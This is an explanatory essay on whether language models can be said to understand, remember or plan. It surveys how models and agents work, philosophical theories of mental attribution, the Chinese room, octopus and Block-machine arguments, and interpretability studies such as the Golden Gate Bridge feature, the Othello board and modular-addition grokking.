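# Do Language Models Understand, Remember or Plan? Graded, All-or-Nothing and "As If" Attributions

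## How language models work and what it means to attribute a mental capacity

A language model is an artificial neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People who use them routinely say that the program understood a question, remembered something from earlier in the conversation or planned its answer. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether such statements are true, and the disagreement is as much about what the words mean as about how the models work. Some think the statements are true in the same sense as they are of people. Others think they are only partly true, or treat them as a convenient way of speaking, like saying that a thermostat "knows" the room is cold.

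### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model operates on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its network consists of layers of simple units, and every connection between units has a number attached to it, the weight. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The final output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next, given the tokens so far:

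P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_(i−1))

Given "To be or not to", for instance, a model might assign the highest probability to "be" (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). To produce a whole answer, the surrounding software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. The software need not pick the most likely token, so Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples a user sees. One striking reply, good or bad, is a single sample from the many replies the same model could have produced, so it is weak evidence about what the model can do.

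Training sets the network's weights. An algorithm runs the network on a stretch of existing text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over text that often contains trillions of words. If a model can supply the rules of grammar or the capital of France, that is because weights that supplied them predicted the text better, not because anyone entered them by hand.

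Most of these networks are transformers, and their central operation is attention. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. At each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into that vector, giving more weight to the more relevant tokens. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from "class" to the vector for "it".

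The first stage of training produces a base model, which continues texts plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on sample requests paired with suitable responses, and on people's rankings of alternative responses, until it behaves like an assistant. Lin stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. The resulting assistant therefore does not contain an intact base model beneath its assistant behavior.

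Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model cannot understand or reason because it only predicts tokens. Later training optimises for more than prediction, and the objective used to train a system does not fully describe what the trained system does. Their reply rebuts one argument against attributing mental capacities to models, but it gives no argument for doing so. To learn whether a model has a given capacity, one has to study the trained model's behaviour and internal activity.

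### Fixed weights, changing text

A model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, so anything a reply takes from a conversation must reach the network through the context window, the text that the model can take into account while producing its next output. If a user mentions a nut allergy on Monday and asks for a recipe ten minutes later in the same conversation, the earlier message is still part of the input and can affect the recipe. If the user opens a new conversation on Thursday, the input contains nothing about the allergy unless the product saved a note on Monday and now inserts it. Lin distinguishes three places where such a system holds information: the weights, the context, and storage outside the model, such as user profiles and documents. Lin attributes much of the confusion about whether chatbots "learn from" their users to mixing these up.

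Storage outside the model matters most in agents, which are systems that act, observe the results and adjust what they do next. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agent of this type as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that writes the prompts, calls tools such as a web browser, keeps records and runs the model repeatedly until the task is done.

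A much-discussed early example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues populated with agents in 2023. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe how these agents work. Each has a plain-English file that begins with a backstory and to which the agent's observations are added. Because the file grows long, the harness has the language model score the notes for importance and select those relevant to the situation. The model then draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which is also added to the file and can change in response to later events. One agent, whose backstory included the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in arranging the party. The language model itself kept nothing between calls, so the agent's continuity depended on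 the file.

### Which thing has the capacity

In "It remembers my allergy", "it" could refer to several things, and whether the claim is true depends on which one is meant. One candidate is the weights alone. They are the same before and after a conversation, so they can hardly remember anything from it, although they could well have a standing ability such as understanding English. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report two further objections to this candidate by the philosopher David Chalmers: that a model in this sense is an abstract mathematical function, and that its behaviour varies so much between conversations that no coherent description fits all of it.

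Hardware is more concrete, but it doesn't correspond one-to-one with conversations either. A company may process successive steps of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may handle many unrelated conversations at once. Many philosophers therefore treat the running conversation as the bearer of any mental capacities. The model as it operates in one conversation, on whatever hardware, is usually called a virtual instance. But some products switch models partway through a conversation, and Chalmers prefers a bearer that survives the switch. He chooses the thread, a chain of virtual instances that take over the same conversational record from one another. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes our conversation partners as virtual entities bound to such threads.

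Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, rejects all of these as lasting subjects. He argues that successive steps of a conversation share only the transcript and an abstract similarity of weights, which is too little to join them into one persisting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also stores information as it runs. For every token it computes keys, which index the kind of information present, and values, which encode the information itself. Later steps use the keys to retrieve the relevant values. In Llama 3 70B, a model at least 20 times smaller than the largest systems, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 such links (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying a signal of 128 numbers. The steps therefore share much more than the transcript. It is less clear whether this amounts to a persisting subject, since the software could recompute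 all the keys and values from the transcript and the weights if they were lost.

A model can also present different characters, such as a pirate in one conversation and a patient tutor in another, and some philosophers attribute beliefs and intentions to these characters. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends this view, arguing that such attributions predict and explain the course of a conversation efficiently, while descriptions of the underlying computation do not. The argument depends on the theory that something has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it predicts its behavior successfully. Someone who rejects that theory can regard the character as merely fictional.

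The last candidate is the whole agent, with its tools and files. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues set out a framework for claims that machines understand. They distinguish a trained system, the same system with access to outside resources, and a larger unit in which understanding need not reside in any one part. For example, when a person prompts GPT-4 through the steps of logic problems, we can ask whether GPT-4 understands the problems or whether GPT-4 and the person understand them as a unit, and the answers may differ. Performance certainly depends on which system is tested. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics test on which models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

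### What makes an attribution true

Philosophers also disagree about what a system must be like to have a belief, a memory or a plan. Three overlapping views recur.

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of. The Smallville agent's file contains a sentence stating its goal of holding a party. If that sentence plays the role of a desire, combining with the agent's information to produce steps towards a party, then on a functionalist view it can be a desire, even though it is text in a file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that functionalism doesn't settle whether a state is a desire until someone specifies that role. David Lewis based the role on everyday platitudes about the mind, which these agents fit almost by design. Psychofunctionalists base it on the scientific theory of human cognition, and they may deny that the agents have desires because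 an agent's inner organisation differs greatly from a person's.

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains and predicts its behaviour well enough. An observer of Smallville who had never seen the agent's file would find little to connect its many conversations without supposing that it wanted to hold a party. For Daniel Dennett, a system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He answers the worry that thermometers would then qualify by requiring that the attribution explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Thermometers fail this test because we can explain them without beliefs.

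Representationalists require a specific kind of internal state, one that has the relevant content and plays the right causal role. To illustrate how this differs from interpretationism, Beckmann and Butlin describe a user who tells a model something personal, such as the nut allergy, and later gets an answer that draws on it. An interpretationist may count this as the model forming and using a belief. A representationalist may agree, but will also look for an internal state that carries the information and contributes to the answer.

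Researchers can test for such states. Millière and Buckner illustrate the procedure with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for the verb "are". A researcher first trains a simple classifier to detect from the network's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the network might not use it. To find out whether it does, the researcher removes or alters the information and checks whether the network gets the verb wrong. Even a positive result doesn't establish that the model has a belief, because a representation must also be capable of being mistaken, and a belief should stay reasonably stable. Models' answers vary with the wording of the prompt, which is evidence against their meeting the stability requirement.

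A few theories add consciousness to the conditions. Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences among those that make up a belief. A system with the right behaviour and reasoning but no experience would then be a borderline believer.

### Truth, degrees and literal meaning

Disputes about whether a model "really understands" mix three questions, and answering one does not settle the other two. The first is whether the attribution is true of the system. The second is whether the capacity comes in degrees or is something a system either has or lacks. The third is whether the speaker uses the word in its ordinary, literal sense or means only that the system behaves as though the word applied.

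The questions about degrees and literal meaning yield a grid of four kinds of attribution.

| | Graded | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal** | Freeborn: neural networks have real but fragmented understanding | Cappelen and Dever: ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent |
| **Not asserted literally** | No named view; Lin comes nearest | Chalmers: models have quasi-beliefs |

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) holds that understanding increases with how compactly a system's internal model captures the structure of its subject and how widely it supports successful predictions. Freeborn proposes a regimented notion of understanding, without claiming to analyse the everyday word, and discusses neural networks in general, leaving language models for separate treatment. The notion is still meant to describe real understanding, not a pretence of it. *Mechanistic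 Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, argues about language models in particular and distinguishes tiers of understanding.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's "Whole Hog Thesis", according to which ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans". On Chalmers's account, a system has quasi-beliefs if one can interpret its behaviour as showing beliefs, whether or not it really believes anything. As stated, this condition is all-or-nothing, though a reader could make it graded, since some behaviour is easier to interpret than other behaviour.

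The remaining cell would hold a statement such as "the model behaves as though it understood French fairly well and German less well", which is a acceptable thing to say. Lin comes close to this by crediting models with "substantial functional understanding in bounded domains" while denying them the human kind. But Lin claims that models actually have functional understanding, so the statement is literal and uses "understanding" in a narrower sense.

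The grid does not record whether an attribution is true, so "it comes in degrees" is not a compromise between "yes" and "no". If we measure understanding on a scale from 0 to 1, the claim that it has degrees means that values between the ends are possible, but leaves open where any particular system falls. Searle (1980) accepts that understanding has degrees in *Minds, brains, and programs*, the paper that introduced the Chinese room. Searle reports understanding stories in English, to a lesser degree in French, still less in German, and not at all in Chinese. But Searle writes that a programmed computer's understanding is not partial, as a person's weak German is, but "zero". Freeborn's scale also has a zero, for systems that merely memorise their training data. Freeborn and Searle can therefore agree that understanding has degrees and still disagree completely about machines.

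A partial "yes" can also mean that a system has some capacities and lacks others. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends attributing at least some mental states to language models, but not the full range we attribute to people. Someone could accept that position and still hold that each capacity is all-or-nothing. Uncertainty is a separate matter, because someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a model understands a question is not claiming that it half understands.

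## What understanding is and the arguments that no language model has it

### Grasping how things connect

Philosophers who study knowledge often start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts relate to one another. A child who has only memorised that a bicycle has pedals, a chain and a back wheel doesn't understand how it works. To understand that, the child has to grasp that the pedals pull the chain and the chain turns the wheel. In their 2026 review, Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher James Woodward, who explains this grasp as an ability to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" Someone who understands the bicycle can say what will happen if the chain comes off.

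Understanding also differs from the feeling of understanding. A student can feel sure that everything in a lecture is clear and then fail the first exercise. Such mismatches are common, so the feeling is a poor guide to whether a person understands.

The relation between understanding and correct performance is more contested. Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP searches a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It gets only 76% right because the formula ignores air resistance. One scientist might conclude that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, since it scores higher. Another might favour EQUATION, since it contains the relation between time and distance, which is at best implicit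 in the table. Only EQUATION can give an answer for a time that is missing from the table.

The two scientists disagree about what understanding consists in. An ability-based account says it is performing well over a suitable range of cases, while a model-based account says it is having the right internal structure and treats good performance only as evidence of that. Either account can add a condition about the system's history. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex, but would be in exactly the same internal state if it had talked to a different, very similar Alex instead. Anyone who says that it understands only the Alex it has met is relying on its history. Some philosophers also require subjective experience, for example to understand grief.

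Before asking whether a system understands something, one has to specify the system, what it is supposed to understand and which account of understanding is used. One also has to check that the evidence fits that account. For example, GPT-4 can score in the top 10% on the bar exam. In a law graduate, that score is good evidence of legal understanding, partly because people who score that high can usually apply what they know to unfamiliar cases. If a model can reach the score without that ability, the score is weaker evidence that the model understands the law.

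### Words, requests, subjects and reasons

Understanding a word means knowing its conventional meaning, the part that stays the same whenever people use it. Understanding a request also requires working out what the speaker wants. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), give the example of a photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon". Even someone who knows who Napoleon was must infer that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat.

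Understanding a subject such as contract law means grasping how its rules and cases relate to one another. Understanding why something is so can be much narrower. A mechanic may understand why a particular car won't start and know little about the physics of engines. People can also understand a request while knowing hardly any of the language, as when a waiter recognises an order for two coffees in Italian. The best-known arguments against machine understanding are mainly about understanding words, because a system for which no word meant anything could hardly understand a question or a subject expressed in words.

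### Searle's Chinese room

Searle was responding to some researchers' claim that programs like one written by Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood the short stories they answered questions about. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, because it drew on stored information about restaurants. Searle tested the claim by imagining that he carried out the program himself.

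Searle imagines himself in a locked room, knowing no Chinese. People pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and for handing certain symbols back. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and questions about it, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands nothing of the story. Searle concludes that a computer running the same rules as a program understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

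The argument has three premises:

1. Programs are formal. They specify operations on symbols that the machine identifies by shape alone.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about hamburgers is about hamburgers.
3. Form is not sufficient for content. In Searle's words, the symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics".

It follows that running a program is not by itself sufficient for understanding. The room is meant to support premise 3, and most replies concern that premise or what follows from it.

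According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the room, and the whole system, including the rulebook, notes and stores of symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The man now contains the entire system and still understands no Chinese. But this answer assumes that a person understands whatever any system inside that person understands, which defenders of the reply can deny. Searle also argues that the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. That describes the Chinese part as it appears to the man, who, according to the reply, isn't the one who understands. Searle's stronger objection is that his critics give no reason, apart from the system's good answers, to credit it with understanding.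 He points out that a stomach also processes information under some description, and nobody thinks that it understands anything.

The robot reply is that the symbols could get the missing content from causal connections to the world. If the computer sits in a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols are causally connected to real hamburgers. Searle correctly responds that this gives up the claim he was attacking, because understanding would then require more than a program. He also imagines himself inside the robot, receiving symbols from the camera and sending out symbols that move the arms, without knowing that he is doing either. This again tests only what the man inside knows, whereas the proposal was that the robot understands.

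According to the other-minds reply, we judge whether other people understand Chinese by their behaviour, so we should judge a computer that behaves equally well in the same way. Searle answers that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we find out. He grants that we would attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like us, but only until we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. The reply doesn't dispute any of his three premises. But Searle must still explain why learning about the program should cancel evidence that we accept in the case of people, and his explanation depends on premise 3.

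Premise 1 fitted Schank's program better than it fits a language model. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the room is persuasive largely because we picture a fixed rulebook that somebody wrote in advance, in which "mountain" and "river" are just unrelated shapes. In a trained network, related words have related vectors, and nobody wrote the rules. Kim doesn't conclude that models understand, only that the intuition needs new support. Searle could answer that a network still does nothing but arithmetic, which the man in the room could do by hand without understanding the text. That is true in principle, but Llama 3 70B has about 70 billion weights and needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. At one operation a second, the man would take about 4,400 years to produce a single token. Anything he noticed while doing this would be very weak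 evidence about whether the whole process involves understanding.

Functionalists can reject premise 3, since they hold that the right organisation is enough for a mind. Even if all three premises are true, they establish only that a program alone is not enough for a mind. A running computer is also a physical object with causes and effects, so to show that no computer understands anything, Searle must also claim that nothing else about the computer makes up for what the program lacks. He supports this claim by observing that the same program could run on a system of water pipes, and by attributing human understanding to the biology of the brain. He leaves open whether other materials could have the same powers.

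### The octopus and the grounding of words

Searle's argument applies to every program, no matter how it was made, while Bender and Koller's is about what a system can learn from text alone. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

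As long as the conversation is about daily life, A may notice nothing. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it can send the kind of praise B used to send, and A will think it sincere. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus must fail here, because a useful answer depends on connecting words with things.

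They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, that is, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand e is to work out i. The octopus observes a great many expressions but never an i. Their argument can be put in the same form as Searle's:

1. Meaning relates expressions to something outside language.
2. A language model learns only from the form of language, meaning the text itself.
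3. Form alone does not carry enough information to learn what expressions relate to.

If so, a language model can't learn meaning and doesn't understand language. To support premise 3, Bender and Koller imagine a model that trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program's output, and then has to run a program. They concede that real code includes tests that state the correct output for a given input. A learner built to interpret these tests could learn something of what the code means. They also cite research in which infants learned Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker but not from television. Infant learning is limited evidence about networks, which learn from vastly more words than any child hears.

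In 2021 Bender and her co-authors gave this criticism its best-known label, "stochastic parrots", for systems that string words together by probability without access to their meaning. Kim thinks it revives the intuition behind the Chinese room.

Bender and Koller also tried the bear problem on GPT-2, a model from 2019. One of its answers was to punch the bear and run to the store. When they asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They argued that no pure language model could do the sum, but later models trained only to predict text did such sums easily. Either text carries more information about meaning than premise 3 allows, or a system can do sums without grasping what the words mean. Bender and Koller discuss the same choice for translation, and accept that accurate machine translation might not require understanding. Someone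 who says the same about sums and the bear problem can keep the argument, but can no longer cite a model's failures at such tasks as evidence for it.

One reply rejects premise 1. Ludwig Wittgenstein identified the meaning of a word with its use in a language, and on that view a person understands "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different contexts. The octopus can use "coconut" appropriately in many messages. Bender and Koller answer that "use" here means what people do with words in the world they share, not how words are distributed in a collection of texts. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that text is enough for structural knowledge of a language, but that no amount of text enables a model by itself to carry out instructions in the world. This is clearly right for "pass me the rope". But for a request such as "shorten this paragraph", both the material and the result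 are text, so a model can carry it out without contact with physical objects.

Another reply appeals to deference to a language community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, set out a version by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen before rejecting it. In the example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, since the proof was Gödel's, but it is still about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. She can refer to him because she got the name from people who use it for him. A model's training text also comes from such people, so the words in it have a history of meaningful use and are more than bare forms. The model's "Peano" may therefore refer to Peano too.

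Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that to borrow a name, a speaker must intend to use it as others do. They quote Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. They add that a speaker's intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, whereas a model encodes "bat" as the same vector in both cases. But only the initial vector is the same, because attention then mixes in information from the surrounding words. This does not show that the model has intentions, which depends on the theories of belief and desire described earlier.

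Even if the appeal to deference succeeds, it may not show that the model understands anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that when a photocopier copies a page about Shakespeare, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, even if the copy was made by accident. They argue that a model's sentences, including new ones, could inherit their meaning from human texts in a more complicated way. Nobody thinks that the photocopier understands the page. Lederman and Mahowald also say that the comparison is harder to apply when models invent names for new things, as they sometimes do, because those names have no earlier use to inherit their reference from. If the model had intentions, they would explain such cases, but the cases are evidence of intentions only if nothing else explains them equally well.

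A third reply is that premise 2 is out of date. Bender and Koller use "language model" only for systems trained purely to predict text, and they accept that a system could learn meaning from data that connects words with things, such as photographs or records of whether a conversation succeeded. Many current models train on images as well as text, assistants also train on people's ratings of their answers, and agents receive results from the tools they use. The octopus argument therefore doesn't apply to these systems, but whether they understand remains an open question. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) challenges premise 3. It reports that researchers can map word representations from language models onto the representations in vision models accurately enough to retrieve visual concepts from text. Text may therefore carry some information about how things look. But the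 researchers construct the mapping, and a model trained only on text may not be able to use it.

### Block's table of answers

Whether the octopus passes depends on what A happens to ask. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) argues that the scenario, used as a test, has severe drawbacks like those of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) describes a machine that would pass any such test of a fixed length without being intelligent.

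Block imagines a machine whose programmers have listed every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party's contributions are all sensible. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next sentence. After each further reply from the user, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. Its replies are sensible whatever the user types, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

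Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, but his example works equally well for understanding. The machine is LOOK-UP with sentences in place of distances, and it is a problem for anyone who thinks that understanding consists only of conversing well. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

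Nobody could build this machine. Block discusses an estimate of 10^1500 conversations for an hour's talk, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. For language models, which do exist, the size of the table matters a great deal. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 20 tokens, or about 15 words, is

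50,000^20 = (5 × 10^4)^20 ≈ 9.5 × 10^93, or about 10^94.

Almost all of these strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^60 made sense, about 10^34 would remain. A model with a trillion weights stores everything it has learned in those 10^12 numbers. Even if each weight could hold a complete reply, the model would have room for replies to only one in 10^22 of the sensible strings. Its training text could not have included most of them either, since a text of ten trillion tokens contains at most ten trillion strings of 20 tokens.

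Pure lookup therefore can't explain how models give sensible answers to the endless variety of prompts people write. It can still explain particular answers. If a riddle and its solution appear many times in the training text, a model may simply reproduce the solution.

The calculation also does not rule out shallow rules, which take up little space and cover any number of sentences. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, looked for keywords. If a user mentioned their father, it could ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Block suggests that a fairly small table combined with a "bag of tricks" of this kind might do as well in conversation as most people.

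Neural networks can learn shallow rules too. Bender and Koller cite two studies of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. In one, BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added versions of the questions with one part negated, so that particular words no longer predicted the answer. In the other, BERT had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and it relied heavily on how many words the two shared. On sentence pairs designed to make that rule fail, it did significantly worse than random guessing.

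## What tests and internal studies show about understanding

Researchers exposed BERT's shortcut by writing sentence pairs on which the shortcut would fail. They can also examine a network's internal activity to find out how it arrives at its answers, which is called mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz use such results to argue that language models have three kinds of understanding. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections. Conceptual understanding connects the many descriptions and appearances of one thing. State-of-the-world understanding connects different things through facts, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. Principled understanding connects many facts through a single rule that yields them all.

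### Concepts: the Golden Gate Bridge

Texts refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by its name, colour or city, and in hundreds of languages. A model can predict the next words better if it treats all of these as references to one bridge. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, looked inside Claude 3 Sonnet for whatever links these references.

The bridge corresponds to a feature, a direction in the network's internal activity, which in practice means a pattern across many units. The researchers couldn't look for a single "bridge unit" because a network represents more things than it has units, and each unit helps to represent many of them. To separate the overlapping patterns, they trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It re-expresses the activity of one layer using a very long list of candidate features, then tries to reconstruct the original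 activity from them. Training penalises it for using more than a few candidates at once, so many candidates come to match one recognisable thing each. The researchers found millions of features, including one for transport infrastructure that responded to trains, ferries and wormholes.

One feature was active when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in pictures or in text in several languages. A feature for bridges in general would respond to the same inputs, so the researchers also checked whether this one was specific to the Golden Gate Bridge. They found that it responded most strongly only to inputs about that bridge.

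Then they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. Claude usually answered questions about its physical form by saying that it was an AI and had none. With the feature amplified, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, and it kept bringing conversations on other subjects back to the bridge.

Amplifying the feature changed what Claude wrote in a way that fitted the feature's supposed content, so the feature helps to produce text about the bridge. Sensitivity and specificity can't show this, because a feature could track the bridge without affecting the output, as a barometer tracks storms without causing them. The result also partly answers the worry that some features found by sparse autoencoders may be statistical artefacts, since an artefact would be unlikely to have such a specific effect. But ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation, so the experiment is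 weaker evidence of how much the feature contributes to an ordinary answer.

Later work traced how features combine. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that in Claude 3.5 Haiku the same core features are active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and language-specific parts of the network handle only the final translation. But a shared feature may still differ from a person's concept. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares the properties that people and models list for abstract concepts. It finds that models rely too heavily on verbal associations and that larger models do not come closer to people. Some of the models' internal features matched people better than the models' answers did.

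### The state of the world: an Othello board

A network can store some facts with little more than a link between features. In an idealised network, one large weight from the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to an "in San Francisco" feature would store the bridge's location. Tracking a changing situation is harder, and the best-known evidence that a language model can do it comes from the board game Othello.

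Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Players take turns placing black and white discs. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of past moves therefore doesn't directly show what colour a disc is now. The model learned to continue the lists with legal moves. It could still do so when the researchers removed every game with a certain opening from its training data, about a quarter of all possible games, so it was not just repeating games it had memorised.

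Li compares the model to a crow that sits outside a window and hears two friends call out their Othello moves. One day the crow starts calling out legal moves itself. The friends find seeds on its perch, laid out like the current board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

To test whether the model represented the Othello board, Li and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the state of each square from the model's internal activity. Simple classifiers did badly, but small neural networks got the error rate down to 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that such a network might be computing the board itself, even if the model never did. It could do this if it recovered the list of moves from the activity and had learned the rules of Othello.

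Nanda and colleagues then found that simple classifiers succeed if they look for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, in place of "black" and "white". A classifier of this type only computes a weighted sum,

score = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activity values and w and b are numbers fixed in the classifier's training, and it answers "yes" if the score is positive. A weighted sum can hardly work out which discs a long series of moves has flipped, so the model must have done most of that work. Both teams also edited the internal record, for example by changing a disc's colour. The model then produced moves that were legal on the edited board and illegal on the real one. This is stronger evidence than the bridge experiment, because the edit predicts exactly which moves should become available.

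Othello has a small board and no hidden information, so the result doesn't show that models track the wider world equally well. Even in Othello, the model seemed to rely less on its record of the board during the last few moves of a game. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Vafa and colleagues, who found that models can do well on existing tests while their internal models, including those of city maps, vary in coherence.

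### Principles: from memorised sums to a method

In another experiment, Nanda and colleagues trained a very small transformer on addition modulo 113. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The researchers trained the network on some sums and kept others for testing.

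The network soon got all its training sums right but most unseen sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". At first the network worked something like the LOOK-UP system, which searches a table of past results, but it ended up with a method that works for any sum.

The method places the numbers around a circle, so that each number n has the angle 360° × n/113. The angle for 55 is a = 175.2° and the angle for 71 is b = 226.2°. To add the numbers, the network combines the cosines and sines of the two angles:

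cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b
= (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722)
= 0.690 + 0.060
= 0.750.

The angle for 13 is 41.4°, and its cosine is also 0.750. The angle for 100, on the other side of the circle, has the same cosine, so the network must also compute the sine to distinguish the two numbers. The matching formula for the sine, sin a cos b + cos a sin b, gives 0.662, which is correct for 13 but not for 100, whose sine is −0.662. No step subtracts 113, because the two angles add up to 401.4°, which is the same position on the circle as 41.4°.

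The network then scores every possible answer by how close it lies to this position. On a single circle, 13 scores 1 and its neighbours 12 and 14 score 0.998, a gap too small to be reliable. So the network repeats the calculation on five circles that turn at different speeds and adds up the scores. With only two circles, the second turning 20 times as fast as the first, 13 would score 2 in total and the next-highest answers, 7 and 19, would score 1.87.

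To find out when this method took over, the researchers switched off the parts of the network that implement it and measured how well the rest performed. They then switched off the rest and tested those parts alone. They found that the method had developed before the jump in accuracy. Throughout training, they had penalised the network for large weights, which discourages storing many separate answers. The jump came when this penalty removed the memorised sums.

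Beckmann and Queloz consider this principled understanding, because a single compact procedure replaced a collection of separate facts and extends to new cases. The network has the internal structure needed for understanding on a model-based account. But it can't use its numbers to count anything or explain why the method works. Someone who thinks understanding requires those abilities can accept all the experiment's findings and still say that the network calculates without understanding.

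### Whether a feature is about anything

Sceptics about all three experiments can point out that a classifier could find jet streams in a climate model's output, yet nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. The edits to the Othello board partly answer this objection by showing that the network uses its record of the board. But any system that predicts well needs internal states that track what it predicts, and a sceptic can accept that these states have effects while denying that they are *about* anything. The metal strip in an old thermostat, for example, bends with the temperature and switches the heating on, but few people would say that it has thoughts about temperature.

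Theories of representation differ on what makes a state be about something. Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from the main theories and argue that language models meet them all. These include that the states carry information about the world and affect behaviour, as in the experiments above, that they take part in recognisable reasoning, and that their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent. As evidence of mirrored structure, they cite Patel and Pavlick, who gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, a few examples that paired names of reddish colours with numerical colour codes. GPT-3 could then match names and codes for blues, so it had evidently learned how colours relate to one another.

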